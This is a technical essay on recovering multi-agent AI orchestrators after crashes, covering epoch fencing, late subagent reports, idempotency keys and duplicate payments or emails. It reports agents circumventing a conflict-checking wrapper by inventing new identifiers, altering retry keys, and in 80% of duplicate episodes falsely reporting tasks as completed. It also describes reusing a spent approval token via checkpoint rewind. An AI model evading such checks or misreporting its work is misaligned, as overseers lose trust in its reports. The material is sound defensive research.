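*NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a takeover in a system for training AI agents, where repeating a request can do more harm than losing it. One cluster of machines trains a model while another runs copies of it on practice tasks. After each training step, a coordinator must update the copies. Only 1–2% of the stored values change in a step, so NeMo-DCR sends just the changes.

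The coordinator sends most updates as XOR masks, which mark the bits the receiver has to flip. To change a stored value from 0x3F01 to 0x3F02, the mask is 0x0003. Applying the mask a second time flips the bits back and restores 0x3F01. If the coordinator dies partway through, its replacement can't tell which masks have been applied, and sending them all again would undo the ones that have.

Once an update is under way, a replacement coordinator proceeds as follows:

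1. It marks the old attempt as obsolete. Receivers then ignore the attempt's later messages, and the service that holds the commit record refuses its commit.
2. It waits until all writes that have already begun are finished and the surviving receivers have confirmed this.
3. It waits until no commit from the old attempt can still take effect, then reads the commit record.
4. If the old attempt did commit, it completes the remaining clean-up. If not, it starts a new attempt that sends complete values instead of masks.

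Complete values give the right result whatever the receivers held before. The wait in step 2 is still necessary, because a leftover mask that arrived after a complete value would flip it back. Step 3 has a time limit because the service refuses every commit after its deadline. If the record shows a commit by another coordinator, the replacement has itself been replaced, so it stops.

NeMo-DCR gives each attempt a new identifier and relies on the central service to track which attempt is current. Jiang and colleagues assume that this service is always available. An orchestrator doesn't control which attempts an outside mail provider accepts, so it needs ordered numbers and a gateway.

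If a receiver doesn't confirm that it has stopped and the coordinator can't remove it, an operator still has to abort the update. An orchestrator likewise needs an operator when it can't confirm that it has destroyed a sandbox.

In 50-step training runs, Jiang and colleagues killed a receiver mid-update every five steps, and every completed update passed its checks. They did not kill a coordinator, so the evidence does not cover the takeover procedure, which is based on reasoning about the protocol.

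### What agent software does on restart

Most agent frameworks automate only one part of a takeover, restoring the orchestrator's own memory. According to van Dongen's *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (2026), LangGraph saves a checkpoint at each node, or step, of a workflow, and Google's ADK and Mastra have similar features. Suppose one step calls an outside service, sends an email and then writes to a database, but the process dies after the email. The checkpoint from before the step doesn't record the call or the email, so the resumed workflow repeats both before writing to the database.

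The post also argues that checkpoints don't prevent two processes from writing to the same session, so developers have to add locks and fencing themselves. The post is on the blog of Restate, which sells an alternative, so the shortcomings it lists closely match the features of Restate's product. But this point is sound, because saving state doesn't involve comparing fencing tokens or epoch numbers.

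van Dongen recommends numbered attempts and a log that rejects entries from outdated ones. This protects whatever is in the log. It can't stop A from pushing to the repository with its own credential, just as etcd's locks protected data inside etcd better than data outside it. A team that adopts such a product still has to carry out step 2 at each outside resource.

Temporal, a workflow engine, records every completed step in a history. When a worker process dies, another worker runs the workflow's code again and takes the results of completed steps from the history. Workflows call outside services through units called activities. If an activity times out, Temporal can start another attempt while the first is still running. It rejects a late result from the first attempt but can't undo an email that attempt has sent, so developers have to make activities safe to repeat.

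Claude Code restores the lead's conversation when a user resumes a session, but that conversation doesn't establish which teammates are still running. The lead needs a list of running processes for step 5.

Teams that run a spare orchestrator on Kubernetes may use the Kubernetes client library to choose the active one. Kubernetes' *leaderelection* (2024) warns that the library "does not guarantee that only one client is acting as a leader". Each candidate uses its own clock to judge whether the leader has stopped renewing its claim, so a paused leader can resume and keep acting alongside its successor. The election can decide which process should begin a takeover, but the winner still has to start at step 1.

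### Testing a takeover

Faults in a takeover show up only when a crash or delay falls at an unlucky moment, so a test has to create those moments deliberately. Sun, Luo and colleagues did this with Sieve, which they presented at the OSDI conference in 2022 in *Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers*. A Kubernetes controller repeatedly reads the state of a cluster, compares it with what users have asked for and acts on the difference, much as an orchestrator does. Sieve disturbs this loop in three ways:

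- It crashes the controller between two related changes, so that the controller restarts with the work half done.
- It makes the controller read an old state of the cluster after it has already acted on a newer one.
- It hides a short-lived change, so that the controller never learns that it happened.

Sieve then compares how the cluster's state develops with and without the disturbance, and reports suspicious differences. It found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers. Developers confirmed 35 and fixed 22, and only 3.5% of its reports were false alarms.

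The comparison is harder with AI agents because two undisturbed runs of the same job can differ. A team can avoid this problem by replacing the language model with recorded responses, since steps 1 to 4 don't depend on what the model writes. Step 5 needs separate tests with the real model.

Injecting random faults can expose problems that nobody thought to test for. In each test, Hadoop's developers used a number called a seed to choose which messages would fail, for example the 2nd, 3rd, 8th and 45th from the NameNode to the second JournalNode. Anyone could repeat a failure by reusing its seed. The developers ran up to 5,000 seeds in parallel and simulated millions of failovers. Apache Hadoop's *HDFS-3845* reports that after several machine-weeks, the tests had exposed cases that the design of the recovery protocol didn't handle properly, and the developers changed the protocol.

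For coding agents, Jarmak proposes killing the process at five points in the life of a task, from before the work starts to after its completion is on record. The most revealing are those between an outside effect and the record of it. These faults would test the takeover in the repository example:

| Fault to inject | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start two replacements for run 7 at once | One gets 8. The other gets no number and exits. |
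| Kill run 8 after the issuer saves the number but before any resource receives it | The next run takes 9. |
| Pause A just before a push, complete the takeover, then wake A | The repository refuses the push, and the refusal appears in the new run's records. |
| Pause run 7's orchestrator instead of killing it, and wake it after the takeover | The gateway refuses its requests, the issuer refuses it a new number, and it exits. |
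| Make the mail gateway unreachable during step 2 | Run 8 starts no work that involves email until the gateway has the new number. |
| Hold one of C's emails between the gateway and the provider | Run 8 records the email as unknown and doesn't send another automatically. |
| Restart the gateway after step 2 | Its mark is still 8. |
| Kill run 8 between steps 4 and 6 | Run 9 repeats the takeover from step 1, and no subagent of run 8 exists. |

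The test should check the outcome at the resources, for example by counting the messages that reach a simulated mail provider, rather than rely on an agent's own report.

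## Handling late results from subagents of an earlier run

The fence handles late requests, but B's late test report needs different treatment because it changes nothing in the repository, may still be true, and took five hours of testing to produce.

The program around the orchestrator should therefore handle requests and results separately. Requests to change a resource go through the fence. Results go to an inbox, such as a table in the issuer's database, which accepts reports from any epoch and stores the epoch with each one. A report's arrival doesn't change the task list, so a late report can't violate Jarmak's contracts by marking a task as done. The inbox can also store a refused push. A's change then becomes a proposal, which run 8 can apply under its own number if the change is still needed.

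### Discard, hold, adopt or rerun

Discarding late results is the simplest policy. It is right when the new run has dropped the task, and wasteful otherwise.

Holding a result means storing it where the orchestrator can look it up, without letting any task depend on it. This takes almost no resources, and an outdated result can become relevant again. For example, if run 8 tries a fix and then reverts it, the branch is back at the code B tested. *PACMI* (2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, similarly calls old memories "not always useless". It keeps the history and tracks which memories depend on which.

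Adopting a result means checking it and then accepting it into the current run under the current epoch number. Other tasks can then rely on it.

Rerunning the task gives a result for the current code, but it repeats all the work and doesn't reproduce the first result. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a second execution samples a different output from the model and its tool calls may repeat effects outside the system. If B's tests create accounts on a shared server, a rerun creates them again. The paper proposes that the orchestrator log every model output and tool response, so that a replay reuses them up to the point of failure. It leaves open how to save an agent partway through its reasoning.

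### Conditions for adopting a result

Run 8 can adopt a late result if four conditions hold:

1. The task still exists in the new run's plan.
2. The inputs are the same version that the subagent used.
3. The instructions and the tools have not changed.
4. No replacement has already delivered a result for the task.

A tool can change even when nobody edits the task. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* describes a request that omits the `private` field when creating a GitHub repository. Version 1.3 of GitHub's tool server creates a public repository, while version 1.4 creates a private one. Comparing tool descriptions may not reveal such a change. Two releases of a reference tool server for Git have identical descriptions of the relevant tool, but the older one incorrectly parses a certain argument as a command option and creates a file, while the newer one rejects the request. The record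 of B's task should therefore include the test runner's version.

The program can check all four conditions in one statement. When it starts a task, it computes a fingerprint, a short string derived from the input files, the instructions and the tool versions. The task list holds the fingerprint needed for the current run, and B's report includes the one B started with.

```sql
UPDATE tasks
SET status = 'done', result = 'report-B', epoch = 8
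WHERE task = 'run-tests' AND status = 'open'
  AND fingerprint = '9f3c' AND epoch <= 8;
```

The database updates nothing and the report stays in the inbox if run 8 has dropped the task, so that its row is missing; if the code, instructions or tools have changed, so that the fingerprints differ; or if a replacement has delivered, so that the status is no longer `open`. The update's last condition is the usual fence, in case run 9 has taken over in the meantime. Because the check and the update are one step, B and its replacement cannot both complete the task.

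For B's report, the answer depends on how the branch has moved:

| What has happened since B started | What to do with the report |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Adopt it. |
| Somebody edited only the documentation | Adopt it, if the fingerprint leaves out files that the tests never read. |
| A renamed a function in two of three files | Hold it, finish the rename and rerun the tests. |
| Run 8 changed the code and then reverted the change | Adopt the held report. |
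| B's replacement has tested the same code | Keep the replacement's report. |
| Run 8 has dropped the feature and its tests | Discard it. |

Comparing whole commits would reject the report even if only the documentation had changed. Git gives every directory an identifier computed from its contents, so the fingerprint can cover just the source code, the tests and the list of libraries. If the fingerprint leaves out a configuration file that the tests read, changes to that file go unnoticed, whereas including an unneeded file only causes some unnecessary reruns.

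The held report is still useful after the rename. If the new tests fail, it shows that the fault entered the code after the version B tested. This works only if the program records the result as "passed at this commit", not just "passed".

### When checking costs less than rerunning

A fingerprint that covers everything affecting a late result can quickly show whether the result is still valid, but the fingerprint often isn't enough. B's tests may have called an outside service whose version nobody recorded, or a change may have touched a file that only a few tests use. The orchestrator then has to decide whether it is worth having a person or an agent read the changes or rerun a sample of the tests.

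Let v be the cost of the check and c the cost of a rerun, including the delay. Let p be the probability that the check rejects the result, and q the probability that a bad result gets through it and causes a loss L. Checking first always costs v. It costs another c if the check fails, and it risks qL. The orchestrator should therefore try to adopt the result first if

v + pc + qL < c.

With v = $6, p = 0.2, c = $40 and q = 0.01, checking first costs an average of 6 + 8 + 10 = $24 if a wrong test report would cause a $1,000 loss, which is less than the $40 for a rerun. If the loss would be $5,000, checking first costs an average of 6 + 8 + 50 = $64, so the orchestrator should rerun the tests. The two choices cost the same at a loss of $2,600.

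A more thorough check can change the answer. If repeating the most important tests raises v to 15 but lowers q to 0.002, checking first costs 15 + 8 + 10 = $33 even at the higher loss.

A rerun's tests can also pass by luck, but the rule assumes that a rerun is always right. If a rerun gives a bad result with probability r, it costs c + rL, and c + rL also replaces c in the cost of checking first. With L = 5,000 and r = 0.01, a rerun costs $90 and checking first costs 6 + 18 + 50 = $74, so adopting is again cheaper.

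The harm from a false late report also depends on its content. A false report that all tests pass can send broken code to customers, whereas an agent can check a report that test 14 fails by rerunning the test, which takes a few minutes. Late reports of failure are therefore nearly always worth reading.

The rate of past changes gives a rough value for p. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) models facts as changing at a constant rate λ, so a fact still holds after time τ with probability e^(−λτ). If the relevant code changes once a day on average and B started five hours ago, the chance that the code has changed since then is 1 − e^(−5/24), or about 19%. This is only a starting value, because real changes come in bursts and a restart may follow one.

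### Why the program must attach and check the number

The simplest way to deliver B's report is to paste it into the orchestrator's context. But "all tests pass" then appears without an epoch or fingerprint, so the model can't tell it from a report by B's replacement.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) shows how much models rely on labels that mark facts as outdated. An earlier version of its agent memory tests included these labels in the text. Removing them, so that the outdated and current versions of a fact differed only in the value that changed, lowered the accuracy of the comparison systems by up to 14 percentage points. The paper's own system uses a fixed rule to drop replaced facts before the model reads anything.

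Writing the epoch number into the text does not reliably make a model ignore stale results. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026), two small models each answered 74 questions, using four numbered statements per question. The prompt told them that a higher number replaces a lower one. Both models answered every question correctly when the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated value.

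The outdated values in this experiment were often true in the real world, while the current ones were invented, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may therefore have favored the old answers because of their general knowledge. An orchestrator has no prior knowledge about B's tests, but a checkpoint or a long conversation full of run 7's assumptions could similarly bias it toward outdated answers.

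The program that starts B should therefore attach the epoch to the report, as it does for requests, along with the task, the attempt and the fingerprint. The program that receives the report should check these values before the model reads it. If the check fails, the model should get either nothing or a short notice that run 7 tested an older commit and that the full report is in the inbox.

### PlanFence and inherited plans

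Late results also include plans. Run 8 may find a plan in shared memory that a subagent of run 7 wrote, and that plan can be out of date even if everything else run 8 reads is current. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives an example in which a planner writes a shipping plan based on requirement 3. The customer then cancels the order, which creates requirement 4. Another agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, follows the plan and ships the order.

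Their system, PlanFence, compares three versions of each input before an agent acts:

- F, the version the plan used
- C, the version the agent now holds
- H, the version the input's owner has now

Checking whether an agent's memory is fresh means comparing C with H, which are both 4 in the example. PlanFence also compares F, which is 3. It finds F by following links that application code stored with the plan, through intermediate documents if necessary. Refreshing the agent's memory cannot hide the mismatch because it doesn't change those links. If the three versions don't all match, PlanFence fetches the current input and allows one new plan. If they still don't match, or if a link is missing, it blocks the action.

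For B's report, F is the code B tested and H is the current head of the branch. A restarted orchestrator that rereads the branch gets C = H, but it has no information about F unless the report includes it.

Chen and colleagues tested the value of that record by changing only the evidence given to another system's validator, S-Bus. When an agent inherited a plan from another session, the validator had no record of what the planner had read and missed all 30 conflicts, but it caught all 30 when the application supplied the versions the planner had read.

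The paper then reports a test on 30 live workflows, such as reservations and software deployments. Each workflow had five agents running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and one requirement changed after the planning stage. When the only check was for fresh memory, the agent acted on the outdated plan in all 30 workflows. With PlanFence it did so in none, and all 30 ended correctly.

The 30 failures are less informative than they look, because the agent received the fresh requirement only after the model had chosen its action. In a separate control, the agent received the fresh requirement first and chose the right action in 28 of 30 workflows, but none of the 30 succeeded. A second agent, the auditor, still read the old requirement and undid the correct action. PlanFence avoids this by passing the checked inputs to the auditor. Run 8 likewise has to give the current version to every subagent that will judge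 or continue the work.

An earlier set of 30 runs addresses more directly whether a model notices by itself. The experiment generated a revision in each run but had no check. In 25 runs, the agent had both the revised requirement and a plan based on the old one. It acted correctly in 10 of these and followed the outdated plan in 15. Chen and colleagues defined this measure after looking at the runs, so they treat it as motivation rather than a test.

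The check is fast compared with a model call. In replayed workflows over simulated mobile connections, PlanFence delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds, while a typical model call in the live workflows took about 600 milliseconds. But an input can still change between the check and the action, and PlanFence checks only the inputs that the application declared, so it complements a fence at the resource but can't replace one.

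### Tests of whether models notice outdated messages

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an orchestrator's judgement. A main agent works on a task while its subagents run, and the benchmark controls when each subagent's report arrives. Its 200 tasks cover eight situations, two of which often occur after an orchestrator restarts. In one, an older report arrives after the agent has acted on a newer one. For example, an old offer arrives after the agent has saved an agreed price of $42. In the other, the same report arrives twice.

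The score runs from 0 to 100. Half of it depends on how the agent responded to the message, including whether it left valid work alone, and half on the final state. Nine models averaged 40.2 on outdated reports and 8.6 on repeated ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on outdated reports, with 53.4, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on repeated ones, with 18.5. A prepared solution scored over 96 on the whole benchmark, so the tasks are feasible.

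A run that ends before the report arrives scores zero, which lowers these averages, so a score of 8.6 doesn't mean that the agents mishandled more than 90% of repeated reports. Several of the models were also small, and newer models may do better.

One recorded case closely resembles B's situation. While fixing a security fault in a web library, one subagent replaced the repository's history. A second subagent then reported that its patch had passed the tests, but the commits it listed were from before the replacement. The main agent was right to run its own check on the current code, and it could do so because the second subagent had listed the commits it tested.

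Zeng and colleagues told three of the models to rebuild their whole remaining plan after every report. Scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, while the number of model calls rose by 7.5% to 10.2%. The researchers didn't record whether the models followed the instruction.

Outdated information is harder to notice when the newer message doesn't mention the older one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 such cases, built from conversations with an assistant. For example, a user says that they cycle to work, and later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The model is then asked whether the user still cycles, for a maintenance plan for the daily ride, and for a commuting plan for the week. The best model gave acceptable answers to 55.2% of the questions. Models often accepted the outdated assumption when it was part of the request. An orchestrator could make the same mistake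 if a late report leaves "since the tests pass" in its notes and a later prompt repeats it.

Merimi and colleagues got much better results by changing what reaches the model. In their tests, a model makes a choice, such as a restaurant for the evening, and news may arrive before the booking takes effect. Five models, from Ministral 8B to GPT-6.1 Sol, changed their choice in 91% to 100% of cases when they received news that ruled it out. When the news wasn't delivered, they kept every outdated choice. In one series, all the models tested scored 100% when the program delivered only the decisive news. When it also delivered related but harmless news, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored 99.2%, but Qwen3-235B fell to 70.3% and Ministral 8B to 59.4%, mostly because those two gave up choices that were still good.

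In the two benchmarks with low scores, the model has to identify what is outdated, while in the decisive-news test a program does the sorting. This supports checking late results in code and showing the orchestrator only those that matter.

Merimi and colleagues also had a model write down, when it made a choice, three to eight events that would make the choice wrong. A search based on these notes delivered 92% of the decisive news, along with 20 misleading items. A search based on all the background facts delivered all of the decisive news, but with 89 misleading items. An orchestrator could write similar notes when it starts B, for example that a change to the database schema would make the report useless. The next run could then read the note even though the checkpoint lacks the reasoning behind it.

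### How OpenClaw delivers late results

The agent framework OpenClaw has unusually detailed rules for restarts. A long-lived process called the Gateway runs its agents, and a restart of the Gateway interrupts their subagents. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* sets out which of them continue:

- A subagent with a recorded interruption resumes in its saved conversation, after a renewed check of the operator's authority. It first checks any tool calls whose outcome is uncertain.
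- If the Gateway died too suddenly to record anything, the subagent's session must still name the exact run from the old Gateway, and no newer run may own that session.
- A subagent that somebody stopped or cancelled stays stopped.
- If the Gateway can't verify who owns a subagent, it reports the interruption to the parent.

Resuming restores the conversation but doesn't repeat an interrupted command. The restored conversation would show that B had started the tests, but B would have to check whether they had finished.

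OpenClaw doesn't automatically resume an interrupted task that it has already closed. An operator can resume it by hand after checking that the parent hasn't replaced the work, which is the fourth condition for adopting a result. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation used "adopting" for a related step: if the Gateway had accepted a recovered run but failed to save it, the Gateway kept trying to adopt the run into its original task until somebody cancelled the task, a newer run replaced it or the Gateway restarted again.

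OpenClaw's Gateway records which parent is waiting for each subagent, so a result can reach the parent even after the parent's turn has ended. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent announce*, the Gateway passes on the finished result without asking the subagent to write a new announcement, and it suppresses duplicates. If the Gateway restarts and replays a batch of results that the parent has already processed, it confirms the batch without running the parent again.

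If the Gateway can't deliver a result, it holds the result for up to seven days and then stops trying. The task still counts as successful, and an operator can read the stored result unless a cleanup has deleted it. However, once the Gateway has recorded a subagent as interrupted and finished cleaning up, it rejects anything the subagent sends later.

The right to receive a result can also pass from one requester to another, and OpenClaw keeps successive generations of that claim. During recovery, the Gateway retires the superseded generations before restoring the current one, so outdated claims don't keep retrying. These generations serve the same purpose for result delivery as epoch numbers do for writes.

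These rules concern who owns the work and who should receive it. None of them compares the code B tested with the code now on the branch, so a team using OpenClaw has to add the fingerprint itself.

Nous Research's *subagent lifecycle api*, for its Hermes agent, takes a simpler approach. It gives each finished result a stable hash and never changes it afterwards, but keeps results only in the running process's memory, for one hour. After a restart, a caller that tries to reconnect gets an error, and the system never starts a replacement automatically. This avoids duplicate work but loses every result that the caller hadn't saved.

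### A resumed workflow that ran finished agents again

In a large job from October 2026, software was too cautious in deciding which results to keep. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code to write *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, a survey of about 400 pages on methods for adapting language models. One orchestrating session launched 20 workflows, which are scripts that start subagents and keep a journal of their results. The workflows started 422 agent runs in total. A spending limit, a crash of the host machine and a lost session interrupted the work.

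The first attempt to resume a workflow in place lasted no more than two minutes and restarted agents that had already finished. Claude Code's workflow tool reuses only the longest unchanged series of agent calls from the beginning of the script. If the third of ten calls has changed, the tool runs calls 3 to 10 again, even if calls 4 to 10 had finished. To recover, the orchestrator instead read the journals, launched new workflows with only the unfinished items, and told each new agent to complete its predecessor's partial file.

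Reusing only the results that come before the first changed call is safe when each call builds on the one before. But many of these agents worked in parallel on separate items, such as one family of methods each, so a change to one call did not require repeating the others. Fingerprinting each call separately would have preserved their results. The fingerprint would have to cover the files an agent reads as well as its prompt, because a file can change while the prompt stays the same. Li and colleagues recommend passing large inputs to agents through files.

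## Effects already under way and requests written anew

An email that subagent C has handed to the gateway may already be on its way to the customer. Raising the gateway's mark to 8 stops only requests it hasn't yet accepted. An email accepted under epoch 7 may still go out minutes later, so a higher epoch number is not evidence that the old run had no effect.

If run 8 sends the email itself, the mail provider may treat it as a new email. A conventional program retries a request by resending the same data with the same idempotency key, but a restarted language model writes the request again, often with a new identifier.

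### How a refund lets a third payment through

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, gives an example of the harm a wrong guess about an old request can cause. A coordinator may make two payments in total, and it permits each of two workers to make one.

1. The second worker makes its payment.
2. The first worker sends a payment request, and the reply gets lost.
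3. The coordinator stops waiting, declares the first worker dead and takes back its permission.
4. The second worker uses that permission for another payment.
5. The first worker's original payment completes.

The workers have now made three payments, although the limit was two. At step 3, the coordinator couldn't tell a lost request from a slow reply. A new epoch number at step 3 wouldn't have helped if the payment service had already accepted the request. Idempotency keys wouldn't have helped either, because the payments in steps 4 and 5 are separate operations with separate keys.

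Zhu and Wang therefore keep a permission charged for as long as its outcome is uncertain. Their ledger puts every unit of the budget in exactly one of six categories:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

A unit is in transit while it passes between workers. It is reserved when a worker has set it aside for a request that cannot be sent yet, and quarantined once the request may have been sent. It becomes committed when the service confirms the payment, and forfeited if an administrator gives up on finding out whether the payment went through. In the example, the budget after step 2 is one committed unit and one quarantined unit. No units are available, so the payment in step 4 can't happen.

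The ledger marks a unit as quarantined before the process sends the request. If the process crashes between those two steps, the unit is stuck in quarantine even though no payment was made. The opposite order would be worse, because a crash could then leave a payment that no ledger entry covers.

A timeout, a dead process or a new epoch number never makes a quarantined unit available again. One kind of evidence that does is a receipt showing that the payment cost less than the worker had set aside, in which case the difference becomes available. The other is proof that the payment did not happen, which has two parts:

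- The service confirms that it never accepted this exact request.
- The service has installed a fence with a higher epoch number, so it will refuse the request if it arrives later.

The fence is needed to block a request that arrives after the service reports having no record of it, and the confirmation is needed to show that the service did not accept the request before the fence took effect. For a reserved unit, the sender's own database is enough if it shows that the request never became eligible to be sent.

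Many outside services can't provide this proof. Some issue receipts but have no fence, so a lost receipt can leave a unit in quarantine forever. With others, the only evidence is the agent's own account, so the ledger can't guarantee what actually happened. The rule protects the limit but leaves some of the budget unusable.

Zhu and Wang checked the rule by having a program explore every reachable state of a small model with two units of budget, two workers and two epochs. None of the 16,592 states broke the rule. When they added a refund after a timeout, the program found a failure within a few steps. They also built a prototype from two processes with separate databases and ran it through ten scenarios, killing a process nine times at awkward moments. In one scenario, the gateway accepted a request before the fence and completed it afterwards. An independent checker found no violations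 in the ten scenarios but caught the version with the refund.

These checks support the protocol's logic, but they involved no language model and no real payment service. The guarantee applies only if every payment goes through a cooperating gateway.

### When the model writes the request again

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a restart can defeat a bank's protection against duplicates. A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent sends the request with a random reference number, and the bank makes the transfer. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and a malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends the money again with a new reference number, so Bob receives $1,000 in total. Both transfers look legitimate because the bank detects duplicates by comparing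 reference numbers.

They tested this with Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none did in the 10 trials without a restore, where the model's memory stayed intact. The test is small, and a random number is bound to change when an agent generates it again, but the comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates. Setting the model to always choose its most likely next word doesn't reliably prevent the change, because rounding in graphics processors can vary between runs.

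Zheng, Yang and colleagues also collected reports about 12 agent frameworks and found at least 45 issues with repeated or leftover effects. LangGraph reran tools after resuming, CrewAI resent emails, and the automation tool n8n repeated charges. None of the 12 guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The survey doesn't measure how often this happens, because it counts complaints rather than tool calls. Some of the issues don't involve restoring a checkpoint. In Claude Code, for example, a tool ran twice after the user approved it.

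A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager issues a single-use token for deleting one customer's data, and the agent uses it. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion. The restored state contains the token but no memory of its use, so the employee can direct the agent to use it again to delete a different customer's data. In the experiment, a service that checked only the token's signature accepted both attempts at reuse, while a service that kept its own list of used tokens rejected every attempt. Two attempts are few, but the result follows from the design. The record of used approvals has to be kept outside the checkpoint, for the same reason as the epoch counter.

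The remedy they propose is a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log:

- If only details such as the reference number differ, the program returns the recorded result and does not repeat the call.
- If the recipient or the amount differs, the program blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work.
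- If the call reuses a spent approval, the program warns the agent before it tries.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues have not implemented or evaluated this remedy, and they acknowledge that the comparing model can make mistakes. If it mistook a genuine second payment to Bob for a repeat, Bob would never receive that payment.

### Choosing a key that survives a restart

A program can recognise a rewritten request without a language model if it computes the idempotency key from the parts that should stay the same. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), each tool's definition lists the input fields that make up the key. For C's emails, these could be the customer and the name of the mailing. A reworded email would then have the same key, and the tool would return the stored result of the first email. By default the tool keeps a key for 24 hours, so a repeat after a longer outage would go through. An intended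 second email to the same customer in the same mailing would need a different value in one of the fields, or the tool would suppress it.

The choice of fields determines whether a repeated request gets the same key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a rounded time. This works for an agent that retries the same call a few seconds later. After a restart, C's replacement has a different identity, words the request differently and sends it later, and any one of these differences changes the key.

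Letting the model choose each operation's identifier is riskier still. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) tested a small model, gpt-oss-20b, with a wrapper that required an identifier for every operation. If the model reused an identifier with the same arguments, the wrapper returned the stored result, and if the arguments had changed, it reported a conflict. The wrapper reported three conflicts in one set of tests, all on work that was already complete. Each time, the model got around the conflict by making up a new identifier. Three cases are limited evidence, but the wrapper depends on the model to detect when it is repeating an operation, which a restart makes difficult.

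The program around C should therefore assign each email an identifier, the effect identity in Jarmak's scheme, before the model writes anything. The program should then store the identifier and the finished text outside the checkpoint before it sends the email. After a restart, it can resend the stored text with the stored identifier without having the model write the email again.

The stored record must include the email's text as well as its identifier, because some services reject a reused identifier if the content has changed. The identifier must not contain the epoch number, which determines who may send the email and changes from run to run. If the identifier changed with it, the provider would accept the same email once per run.

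### How often agents repeat an effect

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, by Jiapeng Li of Microsoft, measures how agents behave when the outcome of a request is unclear. The benchmark has six simulated services, including billing, support tickets and email. Agents carry out tasks such as announcing a software release or charging several customers, and in most episodes one request goes wrong. A grading program compares the result with a hidden record of everything the services did.

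The study covers 25,930 episodes with nine models. A harness is the program that passes messages between a model and its tools. Most episodes ran in a minimal harness, and some ran in one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The table shows the six stronger models' results in the minimal harness for four of the twelve faults.

| Fault | What the agent gets | Episodes with a duplicate |
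|---|---|---|
| The service acts, but the reply gets lost | a timeout | 0.5% |
| The service acts but reports an internal error | an error | 8% |
| The request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | a timeout | 56% |
| The network delivers the request twice | a success message | 74% |

The other eight faults are a request delayed by 40 seconds to two hours, a batch that stops halfway, two kinds of request that never take effect, and four failures with a clear error message. Agents rarely produced duplicates when the request had never taken effect (0.6%) or the error was clear (0.4%).

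The stronger models nearly always check whether an action happened before they repeat it. This works if the reply was lost. If the request is still on its way, they find nothing and send the request again, and then the original arrives. GPT-6 Astra did best on these late requests but still produced duplicates in 25% of episodes. Two weaker models produced duplicates in 18% of lost-reply cases, where checking first would have prevented them.

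Li proved that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests, using an argument similar to Andreakis's theorem about requests in transit. An agent that always resends a lost request will also resend a late one if the delay is long enough.

Waiting helps only if there is a known limit on the delay. The agent must wait for that limit plus the time an effect takes to show up in a search, and then check. When the delay was always 90 seconds, a program that assumed a limit of 120 seconds got 99% of episodes right, while one that assumed 60 seconds got 43%. When delays ranged up to two hours, a program that assumed a limit of one hour got only 84% right, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

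Agents that waited on their own initiative did worse. All 123 that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using a search that lags. For example, if an email takes effect after 90 seconds and the Sent folder is two minutes behind, the email appears in the folder after three and a half minutes. An agent that waits only the two minutes stated in the documentation won't find it.

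Idempotency keys worked much better. Originally, only two of the eleven kinds of write that need a key accepted one. After Li changed the services to accept keys for all eleven, agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents repeated 432 late requests with the original key, and none led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end, and both produced duplicates.

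These results look far better than the 10 duplicates in 10 restored trials, but no agent in the benchmark restarted, so the original key was still in the agent's conversation. In the bank experiment, the restore had erased it. An orchestrator restored from a checkpoint that predates the request also loses the key, so it needs one from storage.

Li also tested a guard, a program of under two hundred lines that intercepts tool calls. It attaches keys where the service accepts them, checks before it lets a repeat through, checks again once the documented lag has passed, and blocks repeats it can't check. It also notifies the model when an outcome is unknown. In the original setup, the guard raised the share of episodes with exactly the right effects from 59% to 76% for the weakest of four models. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%, and GPT-6 Sol fell from 79% to 76%.

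GPT-6 Sol did worse with the guard because the guard's message said the guard would check before any repeat. In episodes with a late request, the model asked a human operator for help 12% of the time without the guard but only 3% with it. Duplicates in those episodes rose from 50% to 71% because the guard can't detect a request in transit either. Once every service accepted keys, 99% of episodes with the guard ended correctly.

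When agents had no way to check, they usually asked the operator, so they produced duplicates in 13% of cases, compared with about 30% when they could check. Automatic retries in a layer below the model did the most harm, cutting the share of correct episodes from 72% to 50%. Duplicate rates varied little between harnesses, from 26% to 30%.

Agents' reports of what happened are unreliable. In 80% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed and listed no operation as uncertain. The services were simulated, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real ones. The instructions also told agents to perform every action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates from late requests rose from 58% to 71%.

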